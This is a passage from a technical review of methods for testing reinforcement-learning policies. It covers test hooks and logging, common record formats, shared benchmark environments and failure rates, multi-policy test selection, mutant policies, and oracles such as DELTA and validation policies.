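- **At a reset:** pre-reset test, pre-reset configuration, the original reset, post-reset test, post-reset configuration.
- **At a step:** pre-step configuration, pre-step test, the original step, post-step test, post-step configuration.

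In Lunar Lander, the original reset puts the craft at the top of the scene. The post-reset configuration hook then applies the push the testing method chose. After each engine command, the post-step test hook can check whether the craft has crashed.

A separate logger stores each step's state, action, reward, next state and end-of-episode flags in a database, and can export them as a dataset. Gross and colleagues used logged actions to compare three searches on the lander, and found a difference that failure counts alone would not have revealed. The policy fired the left engine more often under evolutionary search and fuzzing than under random testing, where it used the main engine more.

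The same hooks work for quite different methods. Gross and colleagues also used them for a metamorphic test of a Cart Pole policy. The test found more than 100 starting situations that the policy handled even though it failed on easier versions of them.

Gimitest standardises where the test input enters the environment, where the oracle runs and how the log stores each step. The tester chooses the bounds, validity constraints, mutation operator, starting inputs, method parameters, budget and oracle. Gimitest provides a place to store parameters but does not prescribe their names, so one tester could store the lander's push as a single entry and another as two. It also does not require testers to record library versions or identify the policy checkpoint. Two researchers could therefore both use Gimitest and still produce results that nobody can compare.

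Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied environments that depend on third-party simulators such as CARLA, and that Gimitest does not yet run tests in parallel. Both limits matter most for driving. In Kang and colleagues' study, random testing took about 18 seconds per CARLA episode, so 5,000 episodes run one after another would take about 25 hours. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) tests in parallel by running CARLA in several isolated containers at once, and the number of scenarios it completes grows almost in proportion to the number of containers.

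### Technical obstacles to a common format

The most familiar obstacle is that Gym and Gymnasium report the end of an episode differently. Software could convert one format to the other, but it couldn't determine whether the policy passed. In Kang and colleagues' study, a MountainCar policy fails if it runs out of time, while a BipedalWalker policy passes if it is still upright at the limit. The oracle field therefore has to specify whether a time-out counts as a pass or a failure.

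Newer libraries solve some of these problems but introduce others. *Jaxnasium* (2026) describes an interface in which the caller passes the environment's state and a random key to every step. This should make it easier to save a starting state and repeat an episode exactly. However, its environments reset automatically when an episode ends and return an observation from the next one, so an oracle written for Gymnasium could check the wrong observation and miss a crash.

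Test settings are harder to reproduce in simulators with uncontrollable randomness, because the same test input can pass once and fail the next time. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that positions deviated from their average by up to 59 cm across repeated runs of identical CARLA scenarios. The variation stayed within 1 cm only if the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision. A record for CARLA should therefore include the machine's load.

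Such differences can change test results. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that their results could change between runs (cited in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing*, 2026). Amini and colleagues found that rerunning driving tests changed the number of failures detected (cited in Valle, Ali and Arrieta, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, 2026). Randomness can come from the policy as well as the simulator. In one of Valle, Ali and Arrieta's case studies, a robot's policy turns random noise into actions, so the robot can act differently from the same starting point.

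When the same test input can give different results on different runs, the record should include the number of runs and the rule for combining their results. Suppose an input leads to a crash in 30% of runs. A tester who runs it once has a 30% chance of recording a failure. A tester who runs it five times and counts any crash as a failure has a chance of about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If the record leaves out the rule, the second tester's method would appear much better at finding failures, even though both testers used the same input.

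Some methods need information that a policy checkpoint does not contain. INDAGO and its extension by Bartlett and colleagues need the results of the training episodes. Xu and colleagues' DreamTest also needs the observations, actions and rewards at every step. It uses these to learn a model of the environment and the policy, with which it predicts how an episode would unfold. With the same number of simulator runs, its best versions found between 22% and 79% more new failures than the strongest alternatives on three tasks. Nobody can run these methods on a standard use case that includes only the final checkpoint. If the use case also includes the training log, a comparison must account for the extra information that some methods receive.

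Multi-agent tasks complicate the policy and oracle fields. Gross and colleagues tested two trained players of Connect Four by varying the position of player 1's first disc. Player 2 won from some positions and lost from others. Each result is a failure for one player and a success for the other, so the record has to name the policy under test. In other tasks the group fails as a whole, as when Cheng and colleagues found three cars controlled by the same driving system blocking one another. Kang and colleagues left out multi-agent methods because many rely on features such as team diversity or measure lost performance instead of crashes.

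Methods that alter the policy's observations during an episode, instead of choosing its starting state, are also difficult to record. Gross and colleagues attacked a Mountain Car policy with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the policy's internal gradients to find small changes to an observation that are likely to change the action. Each observation has two numbers, so recording the changes over 200 steps takes 400 numbers, while recording a starting state takes two. Replaying those 400 numbers on another policy would not repeat the attack, because the other policy would soon reach different states. The record must therefore include the maximum size of the changes and the procedure for computing them. It also needs a field for the access to the policy that the test requires, since a black-box tester cannot obtain the gradients.

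### Existing formats that could be reused

Several formats cover parts of the record, but none was designed for comparing testing methods. OpenSCENARIO is an industry standard for describing traffic scenarios. Scenic is a programming language for defining random scenes. JANI is a file format for mathematical models of systems that change step by step, and VNN-LIB is a format for properties that a neural network should satisfy.

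| Format | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSCENARIO | Starting positions, weather, and the movements of vehicles and pedestrians | Non-driving tasks such as Lunar Lander; mutation operators and testing budgets |
| Scenic | Ranges and distributions for a scene, with rules that exclude invalid ones | How a fuzzer mutates inputs and when it stops |
| JANI | States, actions, transition probabilities and properties to check | Simulators such as CARLA, unless someone first writes a mathematical model of them |
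| VNN-LIB | Bounds on a network's inputs and conditions on its outputs | The environment's response to a decision, and therefore a whole episode |

Scenic is the closest match for the input space and validity fields. A Scenic program could place a car anywhere on a stretch of road and require a minimum distance to the next car. JANI could describe a small task such as Taxi completely, since it has a limited number of positions and actions. VNN-LIB only partly fits the aircraft collision task. It could express the rule that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is within a certain range, but not the rule that the two aircraft must stay apart for the next 100 steps.

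Cheng and colleagues' Drivora has a more detailed template for CARLA, called OpenScenario, which is their own design and not the industry standard of the same name. The template lists the cars under test, other vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, the map region, the weather and the timing of traffic lights. Each car under test has a model, a route, a start time and a configuration file for its driving system. They designed the template because earlier testing tools defined scenarios differently, and some depended on LGSVL, a simulator that is no longer maintained. Drivora connects 12 driving systems with five testing methods, but its developers have so far published only demonstration results.

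The template achieves this compatibility by reducing everything to basic values. A lane change, for example, becomes a list of points that a car follows. This is enough to replay one test, but it doesn't define the input space the test came from. A reader cannot tell whether the fuzzer could move every point separately or only choose when the lane change began. The template would need separate fields for the bounds and frozen dimensions.

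A common record could combine Gymnasium's names and version numbers for environments, Scenic programs for scenes with complicated constraints, and the Drivora template for individual CARLA tests. For raw logs, Towers and colleagues point to Minari, a standard format for reinforcement learning datasets. The remaining fields, such as the mutation operator, the budget and the rule for repeated runs, still need shared definitions, and the testing program should fill them in as it runs.

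## Choosing shared environments and policies

A complete record lets other researchers rerun a use case, but the results of two studies are comparable only if both used the same use case. The table lists eleven use cases from policy-testing papers. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used four of them to find out whether test generators can detect policies trained badly on purpose.

| Use case | Numbers in a test input | Time per episode | Failure rate | Used by |
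|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2, of which 1 varies | 0.07 s | 1.1% | Kang and colleagues |
| Lunar Lander | 2 | – | about 0.5% | Mazouni and Gotlieb; Thomas and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu | 4 | under 0.27 s | – | Pang and colleagues; Mazouni and Gotlieb |
| Cart Pole | 4 | – | – | Mazouni and Gotlieb; Thomas and colleagues |
| Taxi | 4 | – | – | Mazouni and Gotlieb |
| Coop Navi | 12 | – | – | Pang and colleagues; Mazouni and Gotlieb |
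| Bipedal Walker | 15 | 0.10 s | 1.6% | Pang and colleagues; Mazouni and Gotlieb; Kang and colleagues |
| Parking | 24 | – | 1.4% | Biagiola and Tonella; Xu and colleagues; Thomas and colleagues |
| DonkeyCar | 24 | about 30 s | 12.8% | Biagiola and Tonella; Xu and colleagues |
| Humanoid | 47 | – | 6.6% | Biagiola and Tonella; Xu and colleagues; Thomas and colleagues |
| CARLA | 66 or 406 | 18 s | 7.2% | Pang and colleagues; Mazouni and Gotlieb; Kang and colleagues |

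A dash marks a missing figure. The times for MountainCar, Bipedal Walker and CARLA are Kang and colleagues' 12 hours divided by the number of random tests completed in that time. The ACAS Xu time comes from MDPFuzz runs and includes the coverage calculation, so the episode itself is shorter. The DonkeyCar time is an estimate from 50-episode runs that took 25 to 30 minutes.

The papers that build on MDPFuzz and those that build on INDAGO have no use cases in common. Kang and colleagues use Bipedal Walker and CARLA, as the MDPFuzz papers do, but their CARLA has a different input space. Thomas and colleagues took two use cases from each group, but they studied faulty policies and did not compare published testing methods. Betten and colleagues used four Atari games that are not in the table.

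Xu and colleagues ran MDPFuzz on the INDAGO use cases, with a limit of 50 episodes per run. On Parking, it found an average of 0.5 new failures with coverage guidance and 0.7 without, compared with 0.5 for random testing and 14.5 for the best version of DreamTest. The 50-episode limit puts fuzzers at a disadvantage because they learn only from the episodes they run. In the MDPFuzz replication, the fuzzers had 1,000 episodes of random sampling before they mutated anything.

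### What to look for in an environment

A shared set needs environments that vary widely in input dimension and in how long each test takes to run, because both can change which method looks best. In Kang and colleagues' results, G-Model, the fuzzer that generates inputs with a diffusion model, did worse than random testing on MountainCar but better on CARLA. On MountainCar, G-Model ran only 39% as many tests as random testing in 12 hours and found 1,210 unique failures, compared with 5,731 for random testing. The CARLA simulator is so slow that the diffusion model's running time hardly matters. G-Model ran as many tests as random testing there and found 188 unique failures, compared with 157 for random testing.

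In that study, the environment with the most dimensions was also the slowest, so it is unclear which property caused the reversal. A better set of environments would vary dimensions and speed separately. Bipedal Walker and DonkeyCar would make a useful pair because their inputs have similar numbers of dimensions (15 and 24), but a DonkeyCar episode takes about 300 times as long.

The number of dimensions is only a rough guide to difficulty. In Biagiola and Tonella's definitions, 20 of the 24 numbers in Parking record whether each parking space is occupied. All 47 numbers in Humanoid are continuous, but each may move only 0.03 from its usual value. In DonkeyCar, 12 pairs of commands and values describe a track, and many combinations are invalid because the track would cross itself or have too few curves.

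At least one environment should be small enough to test exhaustively, so that the evaluator knows the true failure rate and can see which failing regions a method missed. Only one number varies in Kang and colleagues' MountainCar, so testing 10,000 evenly spaced starting positions would take less than 12 minutes. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped their Lunar Lander policy with 4 million pushes. Bipedal Walker is too large to test exhaustively. Just four values for each of its 15 numbers would give about a billion combinations, which would take more than three years to run one after another. Mazouni and Gotlieb enlarged Taxi to make exhaustive testing impossible, but the original small grid would suit this purpose better.

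The trained policy should also be public. Mazouni and Gotlieb took their Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker policies from a public collection, and Biagiola and Tonella released all three of theirs. Even so, it can be hard to tell whether two papers tested the same policy. For Humanoid, Biagiola and Tonella report 6,965 training episodes, while Xu and colleagues' log has 12,000. The logs must come from different training runs or releases, so the policies may differ too.

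Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker, Parking, DonkeyCar and CARLA would together meet most of these criteria. The main drawback is that DonkeyCar and CARLA are slow to run. Five runs of 5,000 episodes would take about 40 minutes on Bipedal Walker, but more than five days on CARLA and almost nine on DonkeyCar. Running fewer episodes on these two would make the set practical for more research groups.

### How often the policy should fail

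Testing methods are hard to compare on a policy that almost never fails, because they find too few failures, or on one that nearly always fails, because a bad method finds about as many as a good one. Kang and colleagues ran candidate policies on 1,000 random test inputs each and chose ones with low failure rates, from 1.1% on MountainCar to 7.2% on CARLA. In *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the robot-arm policy OpenVLA failed 95.3% of random tests that asked it to pick up objects.

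If a policy fails on a share p of random inputs, n random tests should produce about np failures, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For the Lunar Lander policy, where p = 0.005, 5,000 random tests should produce about 25 failures, give or take 5. The best possible method would make the policy fail on every test, and so find 1/p times as many failures as random testing does on average.

| Policy | Failure rate | Expected failures in 5,000 random tests | Standard deviation | Largest possible gain over random testing |
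|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.5% | 25 | 5 | 200 times |
| MountainCar | 1.1% | 55 | 7 | 91 times |
| Bipedal Walker | 1.6% | 80 | 9 | 63 times |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 360 | 18 | 14 times |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 4,765 | 15 | 1.05 times |

On Lunar Lander, two runs of random testing could easily find 22 and 30 failures, so a new method that found 30 in one run would not have shown an advantage. Repeated runs reduce this problem, but Mazouni and Gotlieb's five runs per method could still have been too few to detect a modest difference between the fuzzers and random testing. On OpenVLA, failure counts vary very little between runs, but even a perfect method could find only 5% more failures than random testing.

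The failure rate is an estimate. The 11 failures in Kang and colleagues' 1,000 tests of the MountainCar policy are consistent with any true rate between about 0.5% and 2%. Their 12-hour random runs later gave 0.91% for MountainCar, 1.81% for Bipedal Walker and 6.61% for CARLA, counting only unique, valid failures. The official rates for a shared set should come from long runs like these.

The failure rate also depends on where the test inputs come from. Xu and colleagues reran the tracks in DonkeyCar's training log and found that the finished policy failed on 12.8% of them. At that rate, 50 random tests should produce about six failures, but in their experiments random testing averaged fewer than one. The logged tracks must have been harder than the ones random testing drew. A published failure rate is therefore useful only if readers also have the generator that produced the inputs.

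### Selecting tests with several policies

Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), by Betten and colleagues, turns the output of any testing method into a set of tests that researchers can reuse on other policies. It works as follows:

1. A testing method supplies a pool of candidate tests. Each candidate is a starting state and a key that fixes all randomness in the simulator.
2. Each policy in a selection set of m policies runs an episode from the candidate.
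3. If every policy fails, MPTCS gives the candidate a score of zero, because the test may be impossible. One success is enough to prove that it is solvable.
4. Otherwise, the difficulty score is the share of policies that fail.
5. MPTCS places the candidate in a grid according to two measurements: how much the states that the policies reach vary, and how confident the policies are in their actions. Each cell keeps only its most difficult test.

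The score can be written as

difficulty(x) = (1/m) × Σ O(x, πⱼ) if at least one policy passes, and 0 otherwise

where O(x, πⱼ) is 1 if policy πⱼ fails on test x and 0 if it passes. With five policies, a test that four of them fail scores 0.8, and a test that all five fail scores 0.

Betten and colleagues tried the method on small versions of Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained more than 100 policies per game, ranked them by reward and assigned the best ones alternately to a selection set and an evaluation set, so that the two sets were about equally strong. A policy failed a test if its game ended within the first ten steps. In one experiment, they used as candidate tests at least 20,000 failures per game that MDPFuzz had found in a single policy. They compared tests chosen by 15 policies with tests chosen by one, running both on 20 evaluation policies.

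| Game | Failure rate of new policies on single-policy tests | Approximate gain with MPTCS | Single-policy tests confirmed solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42.1% | 5 points | 74.3% |
| Breakout | 23.5% | 17 points | 62.6% |
| Seaquest | 49.8% | 10 points | 89.0% |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | 6 points | 38.3% |

When other policies attempted the Breakout tests that the original policy had failed, they passed more than three quarters of the time, so a failure often reflects one training run more than the game. When a genetic algorithm searched directly for tests with high difficulty scores, the gain rose to 23 points in Asterix and 14 in Seaquest, fell slightly to 15 in Breakout, and stayed at 6 in Space Invaders.

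Betten and colleagues also varied the size of the selection set from 2 to 20 policies. The work required grew in proportion to the number of policies, but each additional policy increased the difficulty by less than the one before. This is partly due to how the score is defined, since its maximum is 0.5 with two policies, 0.8 with five and 0.95 with twenty.

The grid matters because difficult tests can all be difficult in the same way. Without it, the 2,500 hardest Asterix tests had a failure rate of about 95%, and a single evaluation policy accounted for 91% of the passes. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies. In Space Invaders, the grid raised the average number of distinct observations per test from about 2 to 31. Breakout was the exception, as the grid slightly reduced that number.

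MPTCS compares tests and policies rather than testing methods, but a shared framework could use it to remove impossible inputs from a use case and to measure whether the failures a method finds also affect other policies. This measure should not replace the failure count, because a company testing one car needs to know about that car's failures even if no other policy shares them.

All the policies in these experiments came from the same training algorithm and script, so they could share a weakness. If that weakness made them all fail a solvable test, the solvability check in MPTCS would discard the test as possibly impossible. Including policies from several algorithms in the selection set would make this less likely.

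### Policies with planted defects

Evaluators normally don't know how many defects a policy has, so they can't tell what share of them a method has found. Mutation testing, a long-established technique in software engineering, gets around this by introducing faults on purpose. Thomas and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning in their tool μPRL. (The "mutants" here are faulty policies, and have nothing to do with the mutated test inputs of a fuzzer.)

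To make the faults realistic, they examined 2,787 items from GitHub and Stack Exchange in which developers discussed problems with reinforcement learning. They identified 48 types of fault and used these to derive 15 ways to damage a training run. The tool implements the eight that work without custom code for each environment. For instance, it can end training too early, make the policy explore too little or set a poor discount factor.

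For each environment and training algorithm, they trained ten normal policies, then ten mutants for each version of a fault, using the same random seeds and training situations as the normal policies. A test generator detects, or "kills", a mutant if the mutant fails significantly more often than its normal counterpart, according to Fisher's exact test with a threshold of p < 0.05. For example, if both policies run 50 tests and the normal one fails 2, the mutant must fail at least 10 (p ≈ 0.03), because 9 failures give p ≈ 0.051. A generator's mutation score is the average share of mutants that it kills.

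Thomas and colleagues discarded mutants as too obvious if they failed in more than 90% of the training situations where the normal policy succeeded. They also discarded faults that did not show up even in the training situations.

They then compared a weak test generator with a strong one. The weak generator drew 200 random test inputs and kept the 50 that the normal policy handled most easily. The strong one used a neural network trained to predict failures to choose each of its 100 inputs from 500 random candidates.

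| Environment and training algorithm | Weak generator's mutation score | Strong generator's mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cart Pole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The mutants separated the two generators clearly on Lunar Lander and Parking but hardly at all on Cart Pole. On Humanoid, even the strong generator missed most of the mutants. The two generators also differed more than published methods would. The weak one was designed to choose easy tests, while the strong one had twice as many tests and trained a separate failure predictor for each type of mutant. These results therefore don't show that mutants could separate two good methods.

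It is also uncertain how closely planted defects resemble natural ones. Their causes are realistic, since developers have made these mistakes. However, people tend to ask for help when training visibly goes wrong, whereas the policies that most need testing are those whose training seemed to go well. Thomas and colleagues also extended the usual range of most settings to make challenging mutants more likely, but then chose the usable version closest to the normal setting.

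The mutants' behaviour gives more reason for caution. On Humanoid with the SAC algorithm, three quarters of the mutants with a changed discount factor were too obvious to use. On Cart Pole with PPO, the training situations could reveal only 10% of the mutants. Some planted faults thus ruin a policy and others have no visible effect, while the natural policies in the table of use cases fail on 0.5% to 13% of inputs. Thomas and colleagues did not compare where mutants and natural policies fail. Lunar Lander would suit this comparison, because a researcher could map all the failures of both and see whether they form similar regions.

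With a realistic mutant, the evaluator knows what went wrong in training but not which test inputs reveal the fault, or whether it causes one weakness or several. A researcher could instead plant a defect that known inputs trigger, for example by blocking a good lander policy's left engine whenever the initial push falls within a chosen range. This defect would be artificial, but the evaluator could check exactly whether a method had found it. A shared set could include a few policies of each kind, and evaluators could report their results separately from those for natural policies.

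### Toy tasks and tuning to a fixed set

One objection to a shared set is that results on small tasks can be misleading. Kang and colleagues criticize the field for relying on such tasks and recommend testing under realistic conditions. Their own results support this, since G-Model's ranking against random testing on MountainCar did not hold on CARLA.

Results from realistic tasks are often less certain than those from simpler ones. On CARLA, the updated MDPFuzz found an average of 291 unique failures and the quality-diversity fuzzer QDFuzz found 195, but both counts varied so much over five runs that the gap is only about one standard error. On Bipedal Walker, they found 11,945 and 7,330, with far less variation. A shared set should include both tasks, because CARLA is closer to what testers care about, but testers can be more confident on Bipedal Walker that one method found more failures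 than another. Claims about driving should rest on the driving results.

Researchers may also tune their methods to the standard use cases, and with enough attempts they could find settings that work well only on those. They can adjust many things, such as the size of mutations or, in QDFuzz, the hand-chosen numbers that describe a policy's behaviour. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's trials, the best settings for MDPFuzz's coverage model differed between ACAS Xu and CARLA, although the gains from tuning were small.

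Mazouni and Gotlieb's proposal already limits this risk, because researchers would run the standard use cases alongside more complex ones of their own. A method that did well only on the standard ones would look suspicious. This safeguard is incomplete, since researchers could pick additional use cases that favour their method.

Held-out policies would be a stronger check. The organisers of a shared set could publish some policies for development and keep others back for the final comparison, much as Betten and colleagues kept their evaluation policies separate. In their Breakout results, most of the failures found in one policy did not carry over to others, so a new policy is a real test. This approach is practical for small tasks, where one group can train 100 policies, but much less so for CARLA.

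The environment should change along with the policies, because new policies alone would not reveal that a method had been over-adapted to the environment. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the terrain in Lunar Lander, and the organisers could hold back a different one. Xu and colleagues similarly tested their failure predictor on parking spaces missing from its training data and on roads with sharper overall curvature. Someone would have to maintain these hidden versions and replace them once they became known, a problem other testing fields have also faced.

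### Vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The eleven use cases in the table can't test VLA models without changes, because none involves a robot arm or an instruction. The general structure still applies, as Kanwal and colleagues showed with four VLA policies in the SimplerEnv simulator. Each test input specifies one of seven objects and its position and orientation, and the policy passes if the robot grasps and lifts the object.

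Their testing method first chooses scenes that differ as much as possible from those already run. Once the tests have produced both successes and failures, it trains a model to predict failure and favours scenes where the policy is likely to fail and that differ from earlier ones. Each method ran 200 tests per policy, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

| Policy | Failures with random testing | Failures with the best version of FATE-VLA |
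|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |

These policies fail far more often than the ones Kang and colleagues chose, even though Kanwal and colleagues picked the task on which VLA models had done best in earlier studies. GR00T-N1.6 and EO-1 still succeed often enough to be used for comparing testing methods, but Kanwal and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA is too weak to justify a complex one.

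High failure rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports that 92.33% of 1,200 generated tests caused a failure. For OpenVLA, the rate was 90.25%, which is lower than its failure rate under random testing in Kanwal and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tests, so this doesn't show that VLAMotor is worse than random testing, but it does show that a failure rate above 90% is not by itself evidence of a good method.

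Compatibility is a problem here too. *VLATest* (2024) describes an early fuzzing framework for these policies. Its developers used it to generate 18,604 scenes for seven models and four tasks, which took more than 580 GPU hours. When the VLAMotor researchers wanted to compare their method with VLATest, it supported only two of their three models.

The pick-up task with GR00T-N1.6 or EO-1 would be a reasonable addition to a shared set. It has few input dimensions, and Kanwal and colleagues have published a replication package. Because all four policies attempt the same task, they could also serve as a small selection set for MPTCS. Any scene that at least one of them handles, even if only OpenVLA, is solvable, so using all four would help to separate weak policies from impossible scenes.

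## Deciding which test outcomes count as policy failures

The number of failures recorded for a given policy and environment depends on the oracle, the rule that decides which outcomes count as failures. Even when the oracle is fixed, a recorded failure may not reflect a weakness in the policy. The task may have been impossible, the failure may date from an earlier stage of training, or chance events in the simulator may have caused it.

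### Five kinds of oracle

In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the first three example rules in the table to small control tasks.

| Oracle | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety condition | Cart Pole: the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units | A policy that stays safe without doing its task |
| Goal within a time limit | MountainCar: the car is not at the top after 200 steps | Dangerous or wasteful behaviour on the way to the goal |
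| Reward threshold | Acrobot, a two-link pendulum: the total reward is below −100 | Serious events that other rewards outweigh |
| Metamorphic relation | Cart Pole: the policy copes with a large initial tilt but not a smaller one | Weaknesses that affect both versions of the task |
| Differential testing | Another policy earns more reward from the same test input | Weaknesses that both policies share |

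Safety conditions are the easiest to justify, since few people would dispute that a fall is bad. But in Kang and colleagues' Bipedal Walker, a robot that stood still for 300 steps would pass every test. Requiring the policy to reach a goal as well would rule this out, but the result would then depend on the time limit. In He and colleagues' version of MountainCar, the policy takes about 130 steps on average. A start from which it took 199 steps would pass, even though that is far worse than usual.

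A reward threshold needs little knowledge of the task, because every reinforcement learning environment already computes a reward. The fuzzer AgentFuzz, which Kang and colleagues describe but did not test, uses one. But the right threshold is hard to choose. Acrobot gives −1 per step until the pendulum reaches its target height, so a threshold of −100 is a limit of 100 steps. The policy that He and colleagues tested averages −81.3, close enough for ordinary variation to take it below the threshold. In two hours of testing, they found about 1,184 failures on Acrobot and between 77 and 252 on each of the other four tasks. The threshold may explain part of that gap. Rewards that combine several aims cause a different problem. Hopper, a one-legged robot, earns reward for both speed and survival, so one that runs fast and then falls could outscore one that hops slowly to the end.

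Metamorphic testing avoids thresholds by comparing two episodes. Gross and colleagues write a metamorphic relation as

r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y))

where P(x) is the result of running the policy from input x. In their Cart Pole test, y is the same start as x but with the pole closer to vertical. If the policy balances the pole from x, it should also balance it from y. A policy that recovers from a tilt of 8° but drops the pole from 3° violates the relation. It also shows that the failure is probably not due to an impossible task, since the same policy solved a harder one.

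But the relation has to be true, and even this one has exceptions. The pole may lean left but already be swinging to the right, so that the lean and the swing partly cancel out. If the tester reduces the lean and leaves the swing unchanged, the pole falls to the right sooner, so the supposedly easier start is harder. Gross and colleagues also point out that satisfying a relation does not prove a policy correct. For example, a policy that dropped the pole from every start would never violate their relation.

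### A challenger trained on the policy's own tests

Differential testing needs a second policy, which can be expensive to train. He and colleagues' tool, DELTA, trains one from data that testing has already produced. It works in two phases:

1. The fuzzer CureFuzz tests the policy for two hours with an ordinary failure oracle. DELTA records every state, action and reward.
2. A second policy, the challenger, learns from these records alone, without running the simulator. DELTA then runs both policies from the same inputs for another two hours and reports an "optimality issue" whenever the challenger earns more.

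With τ_c for the challenger's episode and τ_p for that of the policy under test, the oracle reports an issue if

R(τ_c) > R(τ_p) + δ

where R is the total reward and δ is the smallest difference worth reporting. He and colleagues set δ to 0 in all their experiments. To choose the next input, DELTA favours those that lead to unfamiliar states, those on which the challenger wins by a large margin, and those on which the two policies visit different states.

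Of three learning algorithms, BCQ led to the most reports in every environment. It keeps the challenger's actions close to those in the records. DELTA found 50.2% more issues on average than the best of three existing fuzzers, all of which used the same challenger as their oracle.

| Environment | Mean reward, policy under test | Mean reward, BCQ challenger | Issues reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 |
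| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 |

Since these environments are deterministic, every reported issue is a real case in which a higher reward was possible, but many could be trivial. On MountainCar, the challenger only has to arrive one step earlier for DELTA to report an issue. The challenger is also no better overall, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two mean rewards overlap in all five environments. On Acrobot, where DELTA reported the most issues, the challenger's average is lower. Two equally good policies that behave differently will each earn more reward from some starting states, so a test with their roles reversed would probably also report many issues. A larger δ would limit the reports to differences that matter to the tester.

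Some evidence suggests that the reports are useful. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the original policies on the challenger's winning episodes, mean reward rose in all five environments, and a new CureFuzz run on Acrobot found 265 failures, down from 1,184. They did not fine-tune on other episodes for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from selecting episodes the oracle had flagged.

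DELTA can miss a weakness if the challenger has learned the same flawed behavior from the policy's own episodes, so He et al. call their count a lower bound. They also argue that a challenger's failure to win is evidence that the policy is near-optimal, but this holds only if the challenger could have learned something better from its data.

### Inputs that no policy can solve

Testers can exclude impossible test inputs in advance. In Parking, Biagiola and Tonella never put a parked car in the target space, and they limit how close to the other cars the policy's car can start. Such rules are quick to check but depend on someone's judgement. Kang and colleagues fixed the initial velocity in MountainCar to avoid inputs they considered invalid, such as a start at the bottom of the valley with zero velocity. But in He and colleagues' experiments, the car always starts at a random position with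 zero velocity, and their policy reached the top in 99 of 100 runs. Kang and colleagues' rule may therefore have excluded solvable inputs.

CARLA has so many unstated constraints that Kang and colleagues considered it impractical to check each input directly. They therefore count a failure only if a second, more reliable policy, called the validation policy, succeeds from the same input. This is a form of differential testing, but here the second policy removes failures from the list instead of adding to it.

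| | MountainCar | Bipedal Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the policy under test | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Validation policy | PPO | SAC | CaRL |
| Failure rate of the validation policy | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The check is conservative because it discards every failure that the two policies share, including those from solvable inputs. The rate of counted failures is

P(policy fails) − P(both policies fail)

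Both policies can fail together on at most 2.5% of random CARLA inputs. In the worst case, the check would discard 2.5/7.2, or about 35%, of the failures and reduce the measured rate from 7.2% to 4.7%. If the two policies failed independently, they would both fail on only 0.18% of inputs (0.072 × 0.025), and the check would discard one failure in 40. The actual overlap is probably in between, since difficult intersections are difficult for both policies.

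The validation rates of 0% do not rule out a bias on the other two tasks. If these rates come from 1,000 random tests, like the rates for the policies under test, the true rates could still be as high as about 0.3%. That would be enough to discard more than a quarter of the MountainCar failures.

All these limits apply to random inputs. A fuzzer searches for difficult inputs, where the two policies are likely to fail together more often, so the check could discard a larger share of a good fuzzer's failures than of random testing's. Suppose fuzzer A finds 300 failures and fuzzer B finds 220, and the validation policy also fails on 100 of A's and 10 of B's. A leads by 300 to 220 before the check, but B leads by 210 to 200 afterwards. If the 100 failures removed from A's count came from solvable inputs, the check has reversed a correct ranking.

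Evaluators could reduce this bias by using several validation policies and discarding a failure only when all of them fail, much as Betten and colleagues do for reusable tests. Adding a policy never discards more failures and may restore some. Papers should also report the shared failures separately. Some will be impossible inputs, but others may be the hardest situations that a better policy could handle, which a developer would want to know about.

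### Outdated labels from training

The training logs for Humanoid and DonkeyCar also contained outdated outcomes. When Xu and colleagues reran logged inputs with the final policies, a larger share of the outcomes changed than for Parking.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Outcomes that changed | 91 (2.0%) | 845 (7.9%) | 518 (10.0%) |
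| From failure to pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| From pass to failure | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate before and after | 2.6% → 1.4% | 7.0% → 6.6% | 11.5% → 12.8% |

The overall percentages understate the problem because most outcomes are passes. About 60% of the recorded failures on Humanoid and Parking became passes, as did nearly 40% on DonkeyCar. Earlier studies had treated the logged outcomes as correct when measuring how well a model predicts failures. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the same model scored highest with either set of labels.

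An outcome can change when an episode is rerun because the policy has since learned or forgotten something, or because the simulator is random. Biagiola and Tonella add that a policy in training deliberately tries random actions, one of which may have caused the original failure.

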